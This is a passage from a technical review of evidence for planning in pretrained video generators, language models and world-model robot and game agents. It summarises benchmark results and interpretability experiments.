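| How the model answered | Text (320 stories) | Pictures (100) | Video with sound (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 70.8 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| By majority vote over six reasoned answers | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| After writing down the physical and mental situation | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| With the full method | 90.5 | 91.2 | 90.9 |

The gap between text and video shrinks from six points to zero. Fei and Zhao take this to mean that video is no harder than text once the model has described it in a standard form. But the three columns use different stories, and each of the 28 videos counts for about 3.6 points, so the six-point gap is a difference of fewer than two videos.

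Averaged over all eight models, leaving out mental states lowered the full method's score by 12.1 points, and leaving out the physical situation lowered it by 16.5. The experiment doesn't quite support Fei and Zhao's conclusion that a model needs to represent mental states explicitly to predict what people do. Without mental states, the full method scored 75.8, below the 77.9 that the same models scored by majority vote alone. Some of the 12.1-point drop probably came from removing half of what the method was built to use, which can disrupt it. The gain from the full method is more convincing evidence, particularly because it was largest in scenes between people.

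One of the video tests resembles the silent film of the woman and her cups. Without sound, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 84.8 with the full method, so a model that has learned about people from text can recognise much of what matters in pictures alone. But when the experimenters also shuffled the frames, the score fell only to 80.7, a difference of about one clip. In a false-belief story, what the woman believes depends on whether she left before or after the swap. Since the model did almost as well with the frames out of order, few of these 28 videos can have required it to keep track of who saw what.

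## Planning inside pretrained video and language models

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text or video, rewards a network only for prediction. But a network that can find a route across a crowded room will better predict footage of someone crossing it, and a network that anticipates how a sentence will end can better predict the words in the middle. Networks might therefore learn to plan during pretraining, without anyone adding a program that searches through possible actions.

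### A maze with two ways round

An elf stands in the top left square of a three-by-three grid, a gift lies in the bottom right square, and a lake fills the middle one. The elf can reach the gift in four moves, by going either right and then down or down and then right. If a second lake fills the square above the gift, the elf has to start by moving down. If the second lake is to the left of the gift instead, the elf has to start by moving right.

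A valid route from the elf to the gift is weak evidence that a model planned it. A model that always starts by moving down will solve half of these mazes, and one that saw similar mazes in training could be imitating their solutions. Planning requires choosing the first move based on where each route leads.

Testing both versions of the maze rules out a fixed habit. It also rules out just heading for the gift, because both first moves bring the elf equally close. Testing on larger mazes than any in training makes imitation less likely. But a model can pass all these tests without comparing routes. In a maze without loops, it can repeatedly fill in dead ends until only the route to the exit remains. In the small maze, this would remove the blocked route square by square.

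Stronger evidence has to come from inside the network. If the network compares routes, its activations should contain information about both routes before it settles on one, and editing the encoded position of the second lake should change the first move. A language model writes its moves in order, so these tests apply just before the first one. A diffusion generator works on all the frames at once, so they apply early in denoising, when most of the clip is still noise.

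### The same puzzles as pictures and as text

In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared a video generator and a language model of similar size on the same puzzles. The video generator was CogVideoX1.5-5B, with about five billion parameters, and the language model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with about four billion. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained *adapters*, small sets of added weights, on examples of each puzzle. The video generator received each example as a clip that showed the puzzle in the first half and the solution in the second, always with the same neutral text input. The language model received the same grids in JSON, a text format for data. An answer usually counted as correct only if every square was right.

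The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each model solved after training on 100 or 500 examples. In Hitori, the player shades squares so that no number repeats in a row or column. In Langton's ant, a simulated ant recolours squares and turns by a fixed rule, and the model must predict the grid ten steps later.

| Puzzle | Video, 100 examples | Language, 100 examples | Video, 500 examples | Language, 500 examples |
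|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 21×21 | 94 | 0.5 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Maze, 21×21, after training on 13×13 | 59 | 0 | 88.5 | 6 |
| Shortest path | 70 | 5 | 91 | 32 |
| Sudoku | 60 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| Small Sudoku, 4×4 | 91 | 78 | 94 | 86 |
| Hitori | 92 | 28 | 94 | 64 |
| Winning move in Connect 4 | 85 | 69 | 89 | 69 |
| Langton's ant, ten steps | 8 | 1 | 83 | 21 |
| Checkmate in one move | 8 | 24 | 20 | 44 |

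The video generator learned nearly every task faster. With 5,000 examples, the language model caught up on some puzzles, solving 92.5% of the mazes, but it solved only 52.5% of mazes larger than those it had trained on.

The video generator also did better on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. With two attempts allowed, it solved 16.75%, compared with 8% for the language model. On ConceptARC, which sorts similar puzzles by concept, the results depended more on the video generator. Wan2.1-14B averaged 41% and CogVideoX 33%, while the best adapted language models averaged 24%. Two versions of another generator, LTX, averaged 24% and 19%, perhaps because LTX compresses video more heavily. Wan's biggest lead was on counting, where it solved 83% of puzzles and Qwen solved 13%. On puzzles about order, Qwen solved 27% and Wan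 none.

**The picture format gives the video generator an advantage.** Squares that touch vertically in a picture are a whole row apart in JSON, so the language model has to relate entries that are far from each other. It also has to write the solved grid from the top row down without writing out any reasoning first, so it has to compute the route before it writes any of it.

In one-dimensional cellular automata, a row of cells changes by a fixed rule that depends on each cell's immediate neighbours, which are also next to it when the row is written as text. The language model and the video generator needed roughly similar numbers of examples to learn these rules, though on one rule the language model was right 97% of the time after 50 examples and the video generator 1%. In the Game of Life, which uses a two-dimensional grid, the video generator scored 96% after 30 examples and the language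 model 63%. So a good part of the video generator's lead probably comes from a format that preserves two-dimensional layout.

Pictures don't help every model. Acuaviva and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on 1,000 Sudokus, and it solved 6% from text, 6% from text with a picture, and none from the picture alone. A model has to learn how to use images before they can help it. CogVideoX presumably learned this in pretraining, but giving an untrained copy the same examples would show how much pretraining contributed. Letting the language model reason before answering would also make the comparison fairer to it.

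Chess is the exception in the table. Acuaviva and colleagues suggest that the language model leads in chess because people write so much about it. If so, the lead comes from the content of the model's training data.

None of these scores shows that either model compares routes. The second half of each clip shows the finished route all at once, so the video generator could be finding it by filling in dead ends. The shortest-path task is a better test because a valid route can still be longer than necessary. After 100 examples, the video generator connected the two points in 87% of cases, and those routes were on average only 1.7% longer than the shortest possible. It had learned to produce short routes, but it may have done so by learning what they look like rather than by comparing alternatives.

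### Maze solving without further training

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Google DeepMind's Veo 3 without training it on any puzzles. They gave it a picture of a maze and told it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. It solved 78% of 5×5 mazes at least once in ten tries, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Allowing ten tries is generous, because a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving any maze on each try would solve about 79% of them within ten independent tries.

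Video may not be necessary for the simpler mazes. The image-editing model Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed on all the irregular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn in text characters but fell behind on 9×9 mazes. Format also made a large difference, as Gemini generally had trouble with mazes shown as pictures.

Language may also have helped Veo 3. Its public interface uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved some of the puzzles, such as Sudoku. It is less likely to have solved the mazes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the picture.

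### Early plan commitment

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, looked at how a route takes shape inside a video generator. Most of their mazes come from Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf has to reach a gift without entering a lake. They mainly used a later version of Wan, Wan2.2-14B, which produces a clip in 40 denoising steps. At each step, the network's estimate $u$ also gives its current best guess of the finished clip. In the notation used earlier for Wan, this is

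$$\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,u.$$

The experimenters decoded this guess into video and counted how many pixels changed in each square of the maze to get a rough map of where the elf goes. They measured the cosine similarity between this map and the map for the finished clip. On 163 mazes of 4×4 squares, the similarity averaged 0.93 after only five steps and was close to 1 after ten. The remaining steps mostly sharpened the picture. A second generator, HunyuanVideo-1.5, showed the same pattern, as did Wan on larger mazes.

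Newman and colleagues call this "early plan commitment". The finding shows that the network settles the whole route at about the same time rather than frame by frame, but not that it chooses the route because the others are worse. The network also commits to routes that fail, and clips picked at random solved 40.7% of the 4×4 mazes and 1.8% of the 10×10 ones.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of route depends heavily on chance. When the experimenters added fresh noise partway through and let the network finish again, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25% on their measure, while clips that started from different noise differed by 68%. If the network had compared the routes and picked the best, the starting noise should have mattered much less, at least in mazes with one good route. Diffusion models also fix the general layout of ordinary images early, so the early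 commitment to a route may be the same effect in video.

The experimenters used early commitment to find good routes faster. They started many clips, stopped each after a few steps, and let a separate program score the routes:

$$c = 1 - \frac{d(\text{end},\text{gift})}{d(\text{start},\text{gift})} - 0.5\,\lambda.$$

Here $d$ is the distance in squares and $\lambda$ is the share of frames in which the elf is in a lake. An elf that starts six squares away, ends two squares away and spends a tenth of the clip in a lake scores about 0.62. Only the two best candidates become finished clips. Another method, *chaining*, starts a new clip from the last frame of a promising one.

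The table shows the percentage of mazes that Wan solved with each method. A maze counts as solved if either of the two selected clips was right.

| Maze size | Ten complete clips | Early screening, same number of steps | Screening and chaining, three times the step budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 86.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 6×6 | 43.6 | 55.1 | 88.5 |
| 8×8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 46.8 |
| 10×10 | 9.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 |

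The complete system evaluates alternatives before it acts, much as agents that search over a world model do. But Wan only supplies the candidates. The separate program evaluates them, and it receives the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes. On the mazes from *Reasoning via Video* (2025), which vary in appearance and include traps, the same methods solved 72% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones.

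Wan did worse on larger mazes mainly because the routes were longer. The number of lakes made almost no difference. Even with screening, success fell below 10% for routes of 13 moves or more. The clips last only five seconds, so the elf may run out of time. Chaining supports this explanation, since it raised success on routes of 10 to 13 moves to 67%, compared with 7% for complete clips without screening. On longer routes, success with chaining was only about 15%, because errors add up from one clip to the next.

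In the "decoy" mazes, where the gift is close to the elf but a lake blocks the direct way, only 6% of the clips were right. The detour takes four or five moves, well within Wan's range, so running out of time can't explain the failures. In most of the wrong clips, the elf walked straight through the lake. When the only way to the gift was a narrow corridor of three to seven moves through a maze that was mostly lake, 69% of the clips were right. In a third kind of maze, with an eight-move detour, the gift slid towards the elf in most of the failed clips.

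There were only four decoy mazes, but they most resemble the small maze described above. The result suggests that Wan often moves the elf towards the gift regardless of where the route leads. The small networks on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had the same weakness, predicting that agents would head straight for their goals.

### Words chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets are the usual test of planning inside language models, because the last word of the second line has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a now outdated Anthropic model, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

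Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model planned its rhyme before writing the second line. At the line break, *features* for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. (A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept.) When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. In a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

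This result comes closer to evidence that a model compares alternatives than any of the maze results do, because two possible endings were active at once and changing the ending changed the words leading up to it. The result still doesn't show that the model considered how each line would turn out.

Later studies have tried to find out how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for it. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires the representation to influence all the words leading up to the planned one.

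To test whether language models plan ahead, Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features for "accountant" made the right choice less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had got it wrong. So the larger models plan at least one word ahead.

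They found much less planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words in between also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) got more positive results from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "brick", one model would have written that the house stood for years "enduring every trick", but with this change it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

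They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though there was no longer a line to rhyme with. The earlier words in the second line must already have been leading toward it.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that prepare a short phrase such as "in the night". In the model that Maar and colleagues studied most closely, the rhyme mostly influenced words near the end of the line. Both findings are consistent with planning over the last few words.

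*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests whether models store a plan for the rhyme at the line break of a couplet. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations there. But replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of lines switched to the new rhyme. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept using the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect, although the probe alone would have suggested that they used it.

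*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the line break in small models either. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. These models may still plan a little, since a model that looks back at the rhyme word as it writes can use it to choose the words leading up to the next rhyme.

### Pretraining and later training

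Maar and colleagues tested nearly all their models before and after *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They found evidence of planning in models that had only been pretrained, and generally stronger evidence after instruction tuning. Pretraining on text can therefore produce a little planning by itself.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why pretraining produces so little planning. During pretraining, a language model always receives the correct text so far. If it fails to predict "an", it is given "an" anyway and goes on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model often trains on its own output and must continue from its earlier choices, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this hypothesis.

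Video diffusion may put more of this pressure on a network during pretraining. The network denoises the whole clip together, so while the clip is still very noisy, it can't rely on a correct first move to predict the later ones. It has to make the start and end of a route fit each other. If this explains part of the video generators' success with mazes, that part comes from the training objective rather than the video data, and language models trained by diffusion should show the same benefit.

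Current language models carry out long programming tasks by writing a plan, trying it and revising it when something fails. They can write out several options and compare them before acting, which is planning in the full sense. But their developers have also trained them with reinforcement learning and given them tools, so this success doesn't show what pretraining on text teaches. The models also may not always make their choices through the reasoning they write. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models steered towards a wrong answer often wrote an explanation that justified it.

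Video generators have had less of this later training. Wiedemer and colleagues liken Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning, based on the tasks they tested. If we compare today's best language models with today's video generators, we therefore risk crediting training on text with abilities that came from reinforcement learning.

### Spatial, abstract and social planning

The evidence on spatial planning goes against the hypothesis. A pretrained video generator learned to solve mazes from far fewer examples than a language model of similar size, and it did better on mazes larger than those it had trained on. The picture format probably explains part of this advantage, but these results don't suggest that models learn less about navigating space from video than from text. The video generators CogVideoX and Wan also learned from captions, so it is unclear how a model trained only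 on video would perform.

Results on abstract goals are mixed. The language model was better at chess and at puzzles about order, and larger language models can prepare for a word before they write it. But the video generator learned Sudoku and Hitori faster, and these are abstract too. Which model does better seems to depend on whether a picture shows the problem's structure and whether people have written about how to solve it.

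None of these experiments provides evidence about social goals, where the hypothesis predicts the clearest lead for text. Their mazes contain lakes and walls, but no people whose plans could change. A small change to the maze would fix that. Suppose a woman can reach a cupboard by going round either side of a table, with a colleague standing in the way on each side. One colleague is putting on a coat to leave, and the other has just sat down to eat. In a second version, the two colleagues swap roles.

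A video model that plans only around objects would treat both routes as blocked. One that accounts for the colleagues' intentions should have the woman go past the person who is about to leave, and change her route when the colleagues swap roles. A language model could be given the same scene in writing, as long as the description mentions the coat and the food but not what either colleague intends to do.

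## Agents built on learned world models

A video model can predict what will happen next without having a goal. It becomes part of a goal-directed system when engineers add a goal and a way of choosing actions. The resulting system is a *world-model agent*, which uses a learned predictor to predict the results of its actions.

### From video encoder to robot planner

Assran and colleagues turned V-JEPA 2 into such an agent, called V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). Ordinary video doesn't record motor commands, so the pretrained encoder couldn't relate a command to its effect. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control.

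Each frame of these recordings comes with seven numbers for the gripper's position, its angle and how far it is open. An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. The predictor learns to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from the frames, gripper states and actions so far. The training used no labels for what the person steering the arm was trying to do or whether they succeeded, so the system still had no goal.

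The goal is a photograph of the desired outcome. If $z$ is the encoder's description of the current camera picture, $z_g$ its description of the photograph and $s$ the state of the gripper, the system searches for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

$$\big\| P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \big\|_1,$$

where $P$ is the predicted description after all $T$ actions. The search samples many action sequences at random, keeps those with the smallest distances, and samples again around their average. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the final average, takes a new picture and starts over.

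A real description contains about 360,000 numbers. Suppose instead that it has only two, for how far right the gripper is and how high, in centimetres. The gripper is at (0, 10), and the photograph shows it at (8, 4). The table gives four sampled actions, and the last column shows what would happen with a different photograph. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Sampled action | Predicted description | Distance from (8, 4) | Distance from (−4, 10) |
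|---|---|---|---|
| Right 8 | (8, 10) | 6 | 12 |
| Right 6, down 4 | (6, 6) | 4 | 14 |
| Right 8, down 8 | (8, 2) | 2 | 20 |
| Left 4 | (−4, 10) | 18 | 0 |

The second and third actions are the best two for the first photograph. Their average, right 7 and down 6, leads to (7, 4), which is 1 away from the goal, and the next round samples actions around that average. With the other photograph, the robot would move left. The predictions are the same in both cases, so only the photograph and the distance measure specify the goal.

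### Robot experiments and sub-goals

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained on over a million recorded robot episodes to imitate people's actions, and with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to predict the effects of actions. The table shows success rates in percent, from ten trials per laboratory. They tested Cosmos in only one laboratory.

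| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 | Not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 | Not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 0 |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos took four minutes, even though it evaluated only a tenth as many samples, because it had to generate video for each one. At Cosmos's speed, moving one cup would take over an hour. The success rates are rough. The arm did much better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though picking it up requires grasping it, so the two tests probably differed in difficulty.

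The pick-and-place results also depended on human help. The experimenters divided the task into stages by giving the robot three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system worked towards each for a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it looked only one action ahead. People had therefore done most of the planning, and the robot only had to find the next movement.

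This kind of planner fails when it is given only a single photograph of the final scene. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC never succeeded in 50 attempts with a cup and 50 with a box. If the photograph shows the cup and the gripper on the right, moving the empty gripper to the right immediately makes the scene look more like the photograph, while fetching the cup first makes it look less like it. The video generator Wan made the same kind of mistake in the decoy mazes.

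The paper's solution is a second world model that predicts over longer periods. It plans in *macro-actions*, each of which summarises a series of small movements in four numbers. The first scene in its plan becomes the goal for the ordinary planner, so the system makes its own sub-goals. This raised success from zero to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains all the levels of such a hierarchy together, but had not yet controlled a physical robot.

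A better predictor may also help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to eight billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. The robots worked from a single picture of the goal, and their planning success improved predictably with the amount of computation used in training. They kept the gripper closed after grasping an object only when the predictor had at least two billion weights, and often dropped the object when it had fewer.

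### Dreamer agents

V-JEPA 2-AC searches for an action before every movement. Agents in the Dreamer family look ahead during training instead. They practise inside the world model, where a network called the *policy* chooses actions, the world model predicts the results, and a reward model scores them. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose actions whose predicted results score well. When the agent acts for real, it follows the policy without searching.

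*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer, which learned by playing and was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human recordings or a specially designed series of lessons. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) wanted its successor, Dreamer 4, to learn to collect diamonds from recordings alone, because a half-trained robot can't safely practise in the real world. They used 2,541 hours of human play, including the players' mouse movements and key presses.

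Dreamer 4's goals come from labels. The researchers used a log of events in the recordings to define 20 tasks and to reward the agent for completing them. The network receives a label for the current task, which affects the action the policy chooses. The researchers blocked this label from the part of the network that predicts the next frame, because otherwise the world model might learn from successful players that having an item as a goal is enough to make it appear.

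The agent values a reward $k$ frames away at $0.997^k$ times its full value. At 20 frames per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps 55% of its value, and one a minute away keeps less than 3%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so at the start of a game the diamond is worth practically nothing to the agent. In the test, the agent therefore followed a fixed list of prompts from one task to the next. People supplied these stages of the plan, as they did for V-JEPA 2-AC.

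Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games of Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. A policy based on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Even without practice in games simulated by the world model, a policy that started from Dreamer 4's world model imitated players better than one that started from Gemma 3. Learning to predict video thus helped with acting, but the world model had trained specifically on Minecraft, while most of Gemma 3's training was about other things.

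Hafner and colleagues also tested how much of the video needs recorded actions. They trained world models on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only some of it. They scored the models on a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them. A model trained with 100 hours of actions scored 85% on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. A model given actions only from the game's ordinary landscape scored 76% and 80% in two strange-looking regions that it had seen only in video without actions.

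A world model can therefore learn most of how a scene changes by training on video, and it needs only a little action data to connect those changes to the controls. But this experiment measured how accurately the model predicted pictures, not how well an agent would play. The agent that found diamonds learned from recordings that included actions throughout.

### Robot policies built on video models

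*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes four ways of adding actions to a pretrained video model so that it can control a robot. A system can generate a video of the future and then work out the actions that would produce it, base its actions on the video model's internal features, generate video and actions together, or use video prediction only as an extra training task.

DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built at NVIDIA, generates both together. It starts from a version of Wan with 14 billion weights and learns from about 500 hours of remote-controlled robot work in homes, shops and offices. Its goal is a written instruction. A single network learns to make predictions that follow the pattern

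$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) \; p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video}).$$

The instruction appears only in the first factor, where it determines what the predicted video should show. The actions are whatever would make the robot match that video. In practice, DreamZero follows its predicted video so closely that most of its failures begin with a mistake in the video.

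In unfamiliar places, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the steps in tasks its training had covered and 39.5% in new ones, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The best competing models, which scored 27.4% and 16.3%, were *vision-language-action models*, which start from a vision-language model and learn to output robot commands. They had first trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots, then on the same robot data as DreamZero. However, these scores include partial progress. On a different robot, DreamZero got 49% of the way through new tasks on average but finished only 22.5% of its attempts.

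Training on 12 minutes of video of people doing new tasks, without any action data, also improved the robot's progress on those tasks by over 40% relative to its earlier level. This is some evidence that a model can learn what to do by watching others, once it has learned how its own body moves. But each task came with an instruction in words, so the robot didn't have to work out from the footage what the people were trying to achieve.

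DreamZero does not plan by the definition used here, because it generates one future and follows it without comparing it with others, though Ye and colleagues call the predicted video an implicit plan. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) adapts a smaller video model to predict actions, the camera images that would follow and a *value*, which estimates how likely the robot is to succeed from that point. The robot can act directly, or it can generate several possible actions, compare the values of their predicted outcomes and choose the action with the highest.

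This comparison raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, putting sweets in a bowl and putting one in a resealable bag. It took about five seconds for each two-second series of movements. It also needed recordings of 648 robot attempts. These included failures, because a model trained only on successful demonstrations may not predict that the bag will slip out of the gripper. A version that estimated the value of an action without predicting its outcome did worse.

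Video pretraining helped more in some tests than in others. Without it, the average score on simulated tasks fell by only 3.9 points. The score for folding a real shirt fell by 18.7 points, and the robot's movements became so jerky that the experimenters stopped testing for fear of damaging it.

Researchers disagree about whether such robots need to predict the future while they work. *Fast-WAM* (2026) found that a policy trained with video prediction stayed competitive when it skipped the prediction in use, which suggests that prediction helps mainly during training. *iWAM* (2026) argues that this holds for familiar tasks, but that Fast-WAM falls well behind on unfamiliar tasks and in new surroundings. It proposes extracting the useful information about the future in one pass, without generating the video. If *iWAM* is right, predicting the future during use matters most when the task or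 surroundings are new to the robot.

| System | Where the goal comes from | Where knowledge of actions comes from | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | A photograph | 62 hours of robot recordings | Searches before each movement |
| Dreamer 4 | Task labels and rewards | Recorded mouse movements and key presses | Follows a policy that practised in imagination |
| DreamZero | A written instruction | About 500 hours of robot recordings | Generates one future and follows it |
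| Cosmos Policy, with planning | A written instruction and predicted success | Demonstrations and 648 recorded attempts | Compares several possible futures |

In each of these systems, people supplied the goal separately from the video.

### Prediction, reconstruction and action

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about which kind of training produces the most useful representations for agents built on video models.

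Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, compared ten encoders by training a probe to infer a simulated robot arm's movement from the encoded frames before and after it. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. V-JEPA 2, which predicts representations, scored highest after extra training on actions, at 0.84. Two autoencoders that reconstruct still images scored below zero.

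But VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, scored 0.75. Before the extra training, it scored slightly higher than V-JEPA 2 (0.46 against 0.40), and in a more carefully controlled comparison it scored slightly lower (0.83 against 0.86). Encoders trained on still images by other methods reached at most 0.17. The main difference in these results is therefore between training on video and training on still images. Yeom and colleagues warn that their encoders differ in data and design as well as in objective. When they used some of the representations to train a robot policy, its success under changed conditions did not clearly improve overall.

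*Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, 2026) removed most of those differences by training two identical small encoders on the same videos of a simulated walking figure, one to reconstruct pixels and the other to predict representations. A probe could read the figure's posture and speed better from the reconstructing encoder ($R^2$ of 0.78, against 0.47 for the predicting one), as well as the figure's action (0.44 against 0.23).

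The predicting encoder did better over longer periods. Kosova and Croce trained a world model on each encoder's representation and had it predict many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. Compared with giving the model the true state at every step, this multiplied the error by an average of 6.5 for the predicting encoder and 8.0 for the reconstructing encoder. The predicting encoder was also less sensitive to visual noise, which may be why its errors grew more slowly, but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

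The papers conflict less than their main results suggest, because their probes test different things. Yeom and colleagues showed the probe the result of the action, while Kosova and Croce had it infer the action from the clip leading up to it. That inference depends on knowing how this walker usually behaves, which fine details of its posture may reveal. A planner instead needs to predict where each possible action would lead, and slower error growth helps with that.

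Other results favour representations with less pixel detail. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues compared six representations as the basis for robot world models and found that how good the generated video looked was not enough to identify the best one for planning. They recommend encoders trained to capture meaning. In *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), Yeom and colleagues built a robot policy on a later V-JEPA encoder and report that this encoder did better than several alternatives, particularly in unfamiliar conditions.

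A model can't recover information that the camera doesn't record, whatever representation it uses. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) simulated scenes that look the same but behave differently. In one example, a robot pushes a wall that either slides or tips over, depending on the friction of the floor. Plans based on V-JEPA's predictions could look sensible and still be physically impossible. More video of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because the same footage is consistent with either level of friction. A robot could test the friction by pushing the wall gently.

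### Planning learned from reward

All the systems described so far have a world model that their designers built in. Training by reward can also produce planning in a network without a built-in world model.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

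To find the plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first planned a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

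The routes also improved when the experimenters made the player stand still for five moves before starting. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured the effect of such a pause in a similar network. With six extra steps of computation, 6.9% of all puzzles went from failed to solved, and 2.2% went from solved to failed. According to the paper, the directions of the boxes are not a complete plan, which would also include the order of the pushes and the player's path between boxes. Separate probes could read much of that information as well.

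Bush and colleagues then designed puzzles with a short and a long route to the same place, and altered the network's activations so that it represented the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. For the routes of boxes, the change worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked much less often. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the planning procedure in more detail, through the network's individual filters.

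The maze experiments with video generators lack this kind of evidence. The network represented a route, dropped it when it led nowhere, and acted on the replacement. It received the board as a grid of symbols, so it had learned from neither video nor text. It could rarely get its reward without planning ahead, and its design let it process the same board several times before each move. Predicting the next frame of a video provides no such reward, so a video model's failure to plan may be weak evidence about what information video contains.

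### Other people in the scene

A robot that plans well around objects may still be unable to plan around people. The only actions V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor takes as input are those of the robot's own arm. If the goal photograph shows the blue cup on a tray and a woman is already reaching for that cup, the planner would choose whichever movement brought the camera picture closest to the photograph, even if that meant taking the cup from her. The planner has a goal in the sense that the photograph controls what it does, but it has no representation of the woman's goal to weigh against it.

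The underlying video model may contain more information about people than the robot uses. Assran and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2 on footage from cameras worn by people cooking. A probe predicted the cook's next action one second before it began, from thousands of verb-noun combinations such as "wash sink". The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged across action types. The best earlier system, which used a language model with about eight billion weights, scored 27.6%.

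Video pretraining teaches a model something about what people are going to do. Much of this could be knowledge of routines, since a cook who has just turned on the tap will probably wash something, and accuracy fell when the probe had to predict further ahead. A model could predict the washing correctly without representing why the cook is doing it.

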